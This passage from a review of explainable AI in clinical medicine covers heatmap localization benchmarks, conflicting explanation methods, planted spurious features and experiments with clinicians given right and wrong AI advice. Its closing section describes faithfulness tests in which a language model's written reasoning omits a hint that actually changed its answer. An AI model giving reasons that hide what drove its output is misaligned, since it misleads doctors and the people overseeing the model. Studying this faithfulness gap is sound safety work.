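Localization tests measure whether a heatmap highlights the diseased area, which is closer to what a doctor does when she looks at one. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) used X-rays from Stanford Hospital. According to *SHAMSUL* (2023), two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined the findings on 234 X-rays from one group of patients and 668 from another. Other radiologists then marked the test images independently, which showed how closely experts agree.

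Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that seven heatmap methods all did worse than the radiologists across ten kinds of finding. Saporta and colleagues found that the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own networks on 520 of the Stanford findings. They counted a hit when the hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline of the finding. The hit rate was 58% for the convolutional network, 38% for the transformer, and 89% for the radiologists. The transformer, a newer type of network, did not close the gap with the radiologists, but Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks and may work poorly on transformers.

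The averages combine very different results for different diseases. The convolutional network's heatmaps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but hit thickening of the lining around the lungs only 5% of the time on X-rays from Hanoi. The heart is large and in nearly the same place in every patient, so even an imprecise heatmap can hit it.

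To allow for this, Arun and colleagues averaged the outlines from their training and validation images into a single picture and used it as the "heatmap" for every new patient. They scored this picture and the real heatmaps by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the radiologist's outline, and recall is the share of outlined pixels that the heatmap highlights. The area summarises both over all cut-offs for what counts as highlighted, and a perfect heatmap scores 1.

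| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| One average outline for everybody | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best heatmap method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| A network trained to find the location | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that did significantly better than the average outline. Grad-CAM did no better than the average outline for collapsed lung and scored lower for pneumonia. Arun and colleagues recommend that hospitals wanting software to locate disease use a network trained for that task.

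XRAI also failed both randomization tests, so the heatmaps that best matched the radiologists' outlines were not sensitive enough to what the network had learned. XRAI builds its heatmaps from whole regions of the image, which may explain why they fit the anatomy so well. A doctor who judged the eight methods by eye might well prefer one that gives little information about the model.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much better localization. In a test on 912 CT images, the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the tumour in 91% of cases. A tumour on a CT slice may be easier to isolate than a hazy patch on an X-ray, where the organs overlap. The result shows that good localization is possible, but it comes from the developers' own evaluation of one model, so hospitals can't assume they will get the same accuracy.

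#### When a miss is the right answer

A heatmap that misses the disease may still be faithful to the model. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest to drain the air, so a tube on an X-ray is strong evidence that somebody has already diagnosed the condition. A network can learn to rely on the tube, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight it. That heatmap would score badly against a radiologist's outline of the collapsed lung, because much of the tube lies outside the outline, while an unfaithful heatmap that highlighted the lung would score well.

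Biecek and Samek objected to treating experts' outlines as the true explanation, because a mismatch may come from a bad model rather than a bad explanation method. They added that several different explanations of one decision may be equally valid.

The evidence suggests that both kinds of failure occur. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM localized better when the model was more confident, which is consistent with some misses happening because the network has not really detected the disease. In the newer study, the convolutional network's heatmaps hit 69% of the Stanford findings that the network had flagged, compared with 54% of all outlined findings. The transformer's heatmaps hit only 15% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 37% of all outlined findings. If those heatmaps were faithful, the transformer must have relied mostly on evidence outside the diseased area in the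 cases it got right. That is possible, but Grad-CAM's results for this network also differed from those of other methods, so the heatmaps are at least as suspect as the transformer.

### When methods disagree

Chapagai and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP by how strongly each concentrated its colour on the chest. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, depending on the hospital), while LIME agreed less with either (0.06 to 0.45). For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed (0.51 to 0.62), and Grad-CAM agreed with neither (0.08 to 0.22). A developer therefore can't settle disagreements by always discarding the same method or assuming the two methods that agree are right.

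In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often contradict one another about the same prediction, and that practitioners who run into this usually resolve it with their own rules of thumb. No standard procedure exists for deciding which explanation to believe. Choosing the most plausible one would hide the cases in which the model is doing something senseless.

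Two methods can disagree and both be correct. Biecek and Samek point out that different methods measure different things, such as sensitivity to a small change or total contribution to the output. This is why LIME and the Shapley calculation could give high lactate different scores in Model A. A developer can look up what each method measures, but a clinician who sees "lactate: 34" in one product and "lactate: 22" in another will probably conclude that the products disagree about the patient.

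Heatmaps can also change when developers retrain the same network. Arun and colleagues trained a network twice from different starting points and measured how similar the two sets of heatmaps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. For collapsed lung, the best heatmap method scored 0.64, while two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung scored 0.98. They acknowledged that two networks need not work the same way, so low similarity does not prove that the heatmaps are unfaithful. But a routine software update could change which part of a patient's X-ray is highlighted without changing the diagnosis, and staff could not tell why.

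### Finding spurious features

Explanations have had some of their clearest successes when researchers used them to look for spurious features. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams built models to detect the disease on chest X-rays. They often took images of infected patients and other patients from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The models looked accurate on images from familiar sources but did badly at new hospitals. Heatmaps helped show why by highlighting cues unrelated to the disease, such as text markers near the edges of the images.

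These researchers had many images and a reason to be suspicious. The number of images matters a great deal if a spurious feature shows up only occasionally. In an evaluation of the chest X-ray model *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and saw signs that the model was attending to an image artifact in 9 of them. At that rate, a developer who looks at 50 heatmaps has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one suspicious case (1 − 0.91⁵⁰), while a doctor with one patient has a 9% chance. The clinicians rated the heatmaps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average, but the model had classified all 100 images correctly, so the score doesn't measure how plausible the heatmaps look when the model is wrong.

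It also matters whether the user already suspects a problem. Someone who wonders whether a model relies on text markers will notice colour on a marker, and can cover it up and run the model again. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues planted artifacts in training images so that they knew the resulting models relied on them. They then checked whether feature attributions, concept-based explanations, or lists of the training examples that most influenced a prediction would reveal this reliance to a user who did not know what to look for.

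None of the three methods was effective. They did worst with artifacts that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. A heatmap can show which parts of an image a network relies on, but a blur has no particular location. Feature attributions also wrongly suggested that normal models relied on an artifact. These results seriously limit the use of heatmaps for auditing. Developers can use them to follow up a suspicion, but a clean set of heatmaps is not evidence that a model is free of spurious features.

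All of this assumes that the developers are honest, since people can also manipulate explanations to make a harmful model look harmless.

### Unequal reliability

An explanation method can work better for some groups than for others. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) found this in a system that rates surgeons' skill from video of them stitching the bladder to the urethra after removing a cancerous prostate. The system's explanation was its attention weights, which the developers used to highlight the most important moments of the video.

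Two trained raters marked the moments that justified a rating of "low skill", such as repeated attempts to grasp the needle. Kiyasseh and colleagues compared the system's highlights with these marks, again using the area under the precision-recall curve. The raters typically marked about 30% of a video, so random highlights would score roughly 0.3.

| Needle handling | Smaller prostates (49 ml or less) | Larger prostates |
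|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| St. Antonius Hospital, Germany | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Houston Methodist Hospital | 0.58 | 0.63 |

At the hospital that supplied the training data, surgeons operating on larger prostates got less reliable feedback than those operating on smaller ones. The gap disappeared at the German hospital and reversed in Houston. A hospital therefore can't rely on a fairness check done elsewhere, even for the same software.

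These scores measure how well the highlights agree with human raters, not whether they reflect how the system made its judgments. The system may have relied on different moments when judging operations on larger prostates. If so, the highlights could have accurately shown what it relied on, even though its method was worse.

The same problem affects the remedy. Kiyasseh and colleagues retrained the system with the raters' marks as an additional target, which raised the overall score of its attention weights for needle handling in California from 0.49 to 0.60. A new component that predicted which moments a rater would mark scored 0.68, but it learned to imitate the raters, so its score is not evidence that the moments it picks determined the skill rating. The skill ratings themselves became slightly more accurate in most of the tests, which is some evidence that the system had begun to use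 more relevant parts of the video. The explanations for needle driving hardly improved.

### Whether a heatmap gives away a wrong diagnosis

Even a faithful heatmap would be of limited use to a clinician if it looked the same for right and wrong advice. To test for this, Chapagai and colleagues trained their two networks on the NIH X-rays, then ran them on new X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

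For each flagged finding, the researchers divided the share of the heatmap's colour that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the colour, the result is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Colour spread evenly across the image would give 1. For the convolutional network, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false alarms.

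They then calculated an AUC for how well this value separated correct alarms from false ones, with 0.5 again meaning no better than guessing. They compared the heatmap with a much simpler signal, the network's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the alarm threshold.

| Convolutional network | Colour on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
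| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

At Hanoi, 57% of this network's alarms were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence scores reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50%. At the NIH, selecting by heatmap left a slightly higher share of false alarms than keeping every alarm.

Combining the two signals did not help either. The researchers fitted an error-detection rule to the NIH data and applied it at all three sites, with and without the heatmap measure. The results rule out an AUC gain of more than 0.011 from adding the measure, for either network at any site. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding it made error detection worse. The rule treated concentrated heatmaps as a sign of a false alarm because they were slightly more likely to accompany false alarms in the NIH data, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany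 correct alarms. Much of this reversal probably came from differences in which diseases the network flagged at each hospital.

Part of the reason for the poor results is mathematical. In this convolutional network, the last step averages each feature map and adds up the averages using fixed weights. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the heat *M* in the cells of an *H* by *W* grid therefore satisfies

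Σ *M*(*u*, *v*) = *HW* × (*z* − *b*)

where *z* is the network's score for the disease and *b* is a constant. On a 10 by 10 grid, a score 3 points above the constant always gives heat that adds up to 300, whether or not the patient is ill. The heatmap spreads the score out over the image and adds no independent evidence that the score is right. It could still help if false alarms came from the wrong places, but in these data the evidence for a false alarm usually lay in the chest, just like the evidence for a correct one.

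The measure was crude, however, because colour anywhere on the chest counted as plausible, even on the wrong lung. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, so some of the supposed false alarms in the NIH data were probably real findings that the labels had missed. Chapagai and colleagues also did not show the heatmaps to radiologists, who might have noticed that the colour lay over a healthy part of the lung, or might have taken it as a reason to believe the alarm.

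## Experiments in which clinicians receive right and wrong advice

Few experiments both include advice that the researchers know is wrong and compare clinicians who see an explanation with clinicians who see only the advice. Researchers need to do both to find out how clinicians react to the explanation of a false alarm.

### A biased model and a visible clue

A University of Michigan experiment on respiratory failure gave clinicians both accurate and biased AI advice. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes (short case descriptions) that included each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD had caused the respiratory failure. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two of the nine vignettes without AI advice, was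 73.0%. Six other vignettes came with a model's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals are roughly the ranges of true effects that fit the data.

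| | Rating alone | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Chest X-rays show bone density, which tends to fall with age. The heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density, which gave clinicians a visible clue to the bias.

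To use the clue, the clinician had to notice that the colour lay over bone, realise that bone density is no evidence of pneumonia, and disregard the rating. Even the first step is harder than it sounds, because the ribs cross the lungs on a chest X-ray. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said the problem was that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave about 4 of the 11.3 lost points unrecovered, so the experiment is good evidence that these heatmaps are an inadequate safeguard. It is weak evidence that they have no effect, because the interval includes both a slight drop in accuracy and a gain that would recover more than half of the loss.

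The heatmaps' apparent benefit with the standard model is also small, at 1.5 points, and the two intervals in that row overlap by about two-thirds.

Half of the AI ratings in the experiment came from biased models, which is far more than a hospital should encounter. Based on the estimates in the table, a tool without heatmaps would do more harm than good if more than about 20% of its cases received advice this bad. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%. The difference between these thresholds is as uncertain as the estimates, but in both cases a minority of bad ratings would be enough to cancel the benefit of the good ones.

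### Naming the features of a melanoma

Because a heatmap doesn't show which feature the model used, a doctor who finds a suspicious feature in the coloured area may wrongly assume the model used it. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to solve this with a system much like a concept bottleneck model. It looks for characteristics that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The doctor sees the characteristics in words, with outlines of where the system found them.

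The 116 clinicians in the study had to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles in magnified photographs. They first worked without AI, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with both its diagnoses and its explanations. The rounds were at least two weeks apart. Balanced accuracy, in the table below, is the average of the share of melanomas correctly identified and the share of moles correctly identified.

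| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI, all cases | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnoses clearly improved clinicians' accuracy, but the further gain with explanations could easily be due to chance. Explanations had much larger effects on clinicians' reported trust in the system, which rose by 17.5%, and on their reported confidence in their own diagnoses, which rose by 12.3%. Clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often when it gave explanations, a statistically significant increase.

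Agreement with wrong advice rose by 4.8 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 10.9. The explanations may have had no effect on overreliance or increased it considerably, but any reduction was probably small. Everyone saw the explanations in the last round, so practice could also have caused some of the change.

In that round, the clinicians also saw how certain the system was, but this made little difference to their trust. Their average trust score was 6.95 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it was not. Whether they agreed with the system mattered much more. Over both AI rounds, the score averaged 7.55 for diagnoses they agreed with and 4.8 for those they disagreed with.

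#### What the averages hide

Three other researchers, Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler, responded to the study by distinguishing several kinds of error that doctors make when they work with AI. They also claimed that the best clinicians lose accuracy when they use it. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), who had all worked on the original study, answered in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*. They published counts that compare 109 clinicians' diagnoses before any AI advice with their diagnoses of the same lesions after explained advice:

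| | Clinician right at first | Clinician wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 795 stayed right, 58 became wrong | 199 became right, 160 stayed wrong |
| AI wrong | 82 stayed right, 64 became wrong | 19 became right, 131 stayed wrong |

When the AI's advice was right, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 70% (853 of 1,212) to 82% (994). When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 49% (146 of 296) to 34% (101). Their overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right about four times as often as it was wrong.

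When the clinician and the AI disagreed at first, clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 55% of cases where it was right (199 of 359) and 44% of cases where it was wrong (64 of 146). Even with explanations that named medical features, they were only somewhat more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice.

Some of this switching was probably inconsistency, because clinicians also abandoned a correct first diagnosis in 7% of the cases in which the AI agreed with it. But inconsistency on that scale can't account for a switching rate of 44%.

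In the study by Wies and colleagues, clinicians were more likely to misdiagnose lesions that the AI also got wrong. Working alone, they correctly diagnosed 70% of the lesions that the AI got right but only 49% of those it got wrong. The paper nonetheless describes the AI's correctness and the clinicians' as independent, because the clinicians made their first diagnoses without AI advice. The overlap in errors limits what any explanation can achieve, because clinicians' own knowledge tends to be weakest in the cases where they most need it to overrule the AI.

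Wies and colleagues also compared explained advice with plain advice. Of the 359 cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right, 170 ended in error with the AI's diagnosis alone and 160 with the explanation as well, and they credit the explanations with preventing those ten errors. The improvement is small, and the explanations may simply have made all advice more persuasive, since agreement with wrong advice seemed to increase too.

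#### The best clinicians

The claim about the best clinicians concerns 15 whose accuracy without AI was higher than the AI's 80.4%. They made 26 errors in 205 diagnoses without AI and 38 with explained advice. Wies and colleagues accept that this confirms the claim.

Eleven of the 12 additional errors were on lesions that the AI got wrong. These clinicians were right about 26 of those 39 lesions on their own, but only 15 after seeing the advice. Right advice hardly affected them, because they had already judged most of those lesions correctly.

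The researchers chose these clinicians by their first-round results on about 14 lesions each, so some had probably been lucky and would have done worse in a second round anyway. The comparison is also between explained advice and no advice, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the harm. Advice without explanations might have misled the clinicians just as much.

### Further experiments with images

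A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes several other experiments. In one, by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmap, 31% changed for the worse. If all the others changed for the better, the net gain of 0.8 points means heatmaps changed only about 2% of all decisions.

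Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed information about possible breast cancers, starting with the AI's confidence score and adding maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the more detailed versions than with the simplest one. They also found the detailed versions harder to understand, but their trust in the system did not change significantly. Ud Din and colleagues list this study as evidence of automation bias, in which explanations raise accuracy when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong.

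Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested overreliance more directly in mammography. They collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists, some of whom received incorrect suggestions. Heatmaps didn't reduce overreliance on those suggestions, with or without numerical information about the suspicious features. The researchers made the explanations by hand, so the result can't be due to an unfaithful method such as those in the randomization tests. It suggests that the format itself does little to protect radiologists from incorrect advice.

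In the same review, Ud Din and colleagues report that ten clinicians in a study by Bergomi and colleagues complied with 86% of an AI's predictions about which patients needed to be in hospital. In one passage they apply this figure to cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified, but in another they apply it to the AI's predictions across all formats of explanation. The figure would measure overreliance only if it covered just the misclassified cases, because agreeing with 86% of all predictions could be reasonable if most of them were right. Either way, the figure doesn't show whether the explanations increased compliance, because it describes only clinicians who saw them.

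Few experiments of this kind have tested readable models. In a study also included in the review, Gallée and colleagues showed six clinicians a model's scores for named features and its stored prototypes. These explanations made the clinicians more confident in both wrong and right predictions. Six people are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result gives no reason to expect that readability will automatically protect clinicians from a model's mistakes.

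### Heatmaps that help radiologists search

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, obtained a better result for heatmaps. They asked radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained at least one. All the radiologists received an AI score, and one of two randomly assigned conditions added a heatmap. Average balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap. The difference of 4.7 points (interval 1.1 to 8.3) is unlikely to be due to chance. In a parallel experiment, factory workers inspecting circuit boards also did better with heatmaps, by 7.7 points.

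The AI in the medical experiment had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% and detected 5 of the 7 X-rays with lesions. These figures imply that it also raised 3 false alarms among the 43 healthy X-rays, so it was wrong about 5 of the 50 images. A radiologist who always followed the AI would have had the same balanced accuracy. The radiologists with heatmaps scored higher on average, so they must have overruled some of the wrong advice. The averages don't show whether they overruled more wrong advice than the other group or mainly accepted more right advice.

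The task may explain why heatmaps helped here. Lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook. A heatmap shows the radiologist where to look, and she can then judge whether a lesion is there without knowing how the network reached its result. To benefit from the heatmaps in the Michigan experiment, clinicians had to work out from the colours that the model had relied on something irrelevant. If this interpretation is right, the heatmap worked mainly as a search aid, and it would be less useful for finding a lesion that the AI had missed.

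In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) had 222 physicians each review eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The physicians worked in radiology, internal medicine or emergency medicine. The researchers analyzed six of the eight cases. Some of the advice came with a mark on the X-ray showing where the condition was visible. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the advice to an AI or to an experienced radiologist.

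The marks raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance, although the marks seemed to help them substantially with one difficult case. The marks did not noticeably increase either group's confidence.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so anything that made participants follow it more often would have improved their accuracy, even a mark that discouraged them from thinking for themselves. The results support marking the location of a correct finding, but they don't show what would happen if a mark drew attention to a harmless shadow that the AI had mistaken for disease. The marks also showed where the disease was, not what a model had relied on.

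A later melanoma experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, also found a benefit. It recorded the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. Explanations that used dermatological features raised balanced accuracy by a statistically significant 2.8 points compared with plain AI advice. When the dermatologists disagreed with the AI, their eyes paused more often on the image. This suggests that disagreement made them work harder, but doctors who have accepted a wrong diagnosis don't have that prompt to look again.

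### Advice about treatment

Researchers can usually check a diagnosis against a biopsy or an expert panel, but it can be much harder to say which treatment is right. For example, doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The doses they choose differ widely, and decades of research have not settled which are right.

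Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions, not whether it improved them. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for 16 simulated cases. They always saw the patient's data. In some cases they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommendation with a simple explanation that listed which of the patient's data had mattered most.

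| Additional information | Average difference in fluid dose from doctors with patient data only |
|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour |
| AI recommendation | 90 ml per hour |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 ml per hour |

The AI recommendation had a statistically significant effect on prescriptions, but adding the explanation did not increase that effect. The same was true for vasopressors. Doctors took an average of 79 seconds per case with the plain recommendation and 83 seconds with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance, so they apparently spent little time examining the explanation.

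Senior doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 1.97 out of 5, and trainees rated it at 2.22. A doctor's rating did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice, so a hospital that asked its staff whether explanations were useful would learn little about whose prescriptions the advice was changing. An eye-tracking study by the same team, which Ud Din and colleagues summarise, found that doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

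Several doctors complained that the data in the explanations were not physiologically plausible reasons for the doses. Nagendran and colleagues saw a dilemma for developers, because AI is attractive partly for finding patterns that doctors have never noticed, but a truthful explanation of such a pattern may look like a mistake. A doctor who tries to catch errors by rejecting advice whenever the explanation looks odd will also reject some of the AI's discoveries.

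Because nobody knows the correct dose in these cases, the experiment can't show whether explanations help doctors reject bad recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues cite another experiment, in which a tool for choosing psychiatric medication gave some deliberately poor recommendations, and explanations did not protect users from them. They also cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem, so baseline error detection can be very low.

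#### Insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of explanations for an AI's insulin doses. Eight clinicians recommended doses for 40 hospital records, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and then with its dose and an explanation. The researchers measured how far each recommendation was from the dose a panel of three specialists chose.

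| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Explained advice was significantly better than no advice, but its advantage over a recommended dose without an explanation was not statistically significant. With eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It also pooled all the AI's doses, so it gives no separate result for bad recommendations.

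A further concern is that the researchers adjusted the explanation method until its output agreed with medical knowledge. The method is related to Shapley values and scores pairs of inputs as well as single ones. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down and his blood glucose had then gone up. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the AI's recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. After the adjustment, the explanation showed it raising the dose.

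But the adjustment changed only the explanation, not the model that calculated the dose. If that model really had responded in the wrong direction, the original explanation was a warning, and the adjustment hid it. Specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the adjusted explanations to be fully correct, up from 52.5%, but they were judging whether the explanations agreed with medical knowledge. Clinicians can't use an explanation that always agrees with medical knowledge to detect a model that departs from it.

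He and colleagues also tested false explanations in ten cases. They kept the AI's doses but, without telling the clinicians, shuffled the explanations so that the reasons made no sense. The benefit of AI assistance, measured by a score that combined accuracy with confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed. This is evidence that the clinicians were reacting to the content of the explanations. It shows that a bad explanation can make good advice less useful, but it doesn't show whether a good explanation helps clinicians recognize bad advice.

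#### Predictions about lung cancer

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* reports results for 20 physicians who predicted outcomes for patients with lung cancer. Each assessed ten real cases, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP scores. Their accuracy in predicting whether a patient's disease would come under control rose from 57% alone to 65% with the model's output. They identified 87% of the patients whose disease came under control, up from 72%, but became slightly worse at identifying those whose disease did not.

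The study had no round with the prediction alone, so it cannot show whether the SHAP scores contributed anything. The melanoma and insulin studies did include such a round, and in both the benefits came largely from the advice itself. Comparing only explained AI with no AI would have made those benefits look like an effect of the explanations.

### Experience

The experiments differ on who benefits most from explanations. In Gaube and colleagues' study, physicians without specialist training in radiology benefited most, and in the insulin study, the four junior clinicians did. But among the melanoma clinicians, those with more experience of examining magnified skin images tended to gain slightly more from explanations, while those who rarely did such examinations became less accurate.

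The difference may come from the quality of the advice. Less experienced clinicians have more to gain from following correct advice, which is all that Gaube and colleagues gave them. When some of the advice is wrong, following it more closely is risky. The insulin study fits this account, since its junior clinicians gained the most from the proper explanations and were also the most vulnerable to the shuffled ones. But the groups were small, and the studies used different tasks and explanations, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

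### Effects by type of advice

All but the last three rows of the table show the effect of adding explanations to plain AI advice. "Pooled" means the figure covers right and wrong advice together.

| Advice | Study | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | University of Michigan, standard model | Accuracy +1.5 points |
| Right | Gaube and colleagues, internal and emergency physicians | Accuracy +5.7% |
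| Right | Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | Accuracy +3.4%, not significant |
| Right, clinician wrong at first | Wies and colleagues, melanoma | Errors down from 170 to 160 of 359 |
| Biased | University of Michigan, biased models | Accuracy +2.3 points (−2.7 to 7.2), not significant |
| Wrong | Chanda and colleagues, melanoma | Agreement with wrong advice +4.8 points (−1.2 to 10.9), not significant |
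| Wrong | Mammography study in Ud Din and colleagues | No reduction in overreliance |
| Wrong | Psychiatric medication study in Nagendran and colleagues | No protection from poor recommendations |
| Pooled | Senoner and colleagues, lung lesions | Balanced accuracy +4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) |
| Pooled | *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | Balanced accuracy +2.8 points |
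| Pooled | Chanda and colleagues, melanoma | Balanced accuracy +0.9 points, not significant |
| Pooled | Neurosurgery study in Ud Din and colleagues | Accuracy +0.8 points, not significant |
| Never separated | He and colleagues, insulin | Average error 0.12 units lower, not significant |
| Never separated, as no dose is known to be right | Nagendran and colleagues, sepsis | No increase in the influence of the advice |
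| Right and wrong, explained AI against no AI | Wies and colleagues, all clinicians | Accuracy +12 points with right advice, −15 with wrong advice |
| Pooled, explained AI against no AI | Wies and colleagues, best 15 clinicians | Errors up from 26 to 38 of 205 |
| Pooled, explained AI against no AI | *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* | Accuracy +8 points |

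## Written explanations from language models

Most explanations in these experiments were heatmaps, marks on an image or short lists of features. A language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, can write out its reasons instead. For a patient with chest pain, it might recommend a scan for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and explain that she took a long flight last week and has a heart rate of 115 and a swollen calf.

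Software computes a heatmap from a network by a fixed procedure, but a language model writes the reasons for its advice in much the same way as it writes everything else. Unlike a heatmap, these reasons name the findings. They follow the form doctors use with each other, a finding and then what it implies. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) calls asking a model to justify its answer very intuitive, since the model can produce readable text. However, the reasons a model gives may have had no influence on its answer.

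### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A language model's next word depends on all the words before it, so it matters whether the reasons or the answer come first. Let *x* be the patient's case, *r* the written reasons and *a* the answer:

- reasons first: the model draws *r* from P(*r* | *x*), then *a* from P(*a* | *x*, *r*)
- answer first: the model draws *a* from P(*a* | *x*), then *r* from P(*r* | *x*, *a*)

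If the answer comes first, the reasons cannot have influenced it, however sensible they are. They are a post-hoc explanation.

Reasoning written before the answer, usually called a chain of thought, is closer to intrinsic interpretability than an explanation written afterwards, because it is an input to the calculation that produces the answer. People can read the reasoning, but they can't read how the network's weights turn the case *x* and the reasoning *r* into the answer *a*. If P(*a* | *x*, *r*) is nearly the same whatever *r* contains, the reasoning does not explain the answer. A concept bottleneck model's diagnosis depends only on the listed findings, whereas a language model still has the whole case available when it answers and can use details that do not appear in its reasoning.

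The clinician may not see the original reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that many products hide it and display a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing". Such a summary is an account added afterwards, even if the reasoning itself came before the answer.

### Testing whether the reasons are faithful

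In one standard test of faithfulness, researchers ask the model the same question with and without a hint. They select the questions on which the hint changes the answer and count how many of the reasoning texts mention the hint. In a medical version, the hint could be a line in the referral letter, such as "The family doctor suspects pulmonary embolism."

Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer on 100 of 500 questions, and 30 of those 100 texts mention the hint. Some of the switches may be due to chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If repeating the questions without a hint produces 10 such switches, the hint caused about 90, and the texts mention it in at most a third of those cases. In the others, a hospital doctor would read about the swollen calf and the heart rate, think that the software had reached the family doctor's diagnosis independently,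 and so count one opinion twice.

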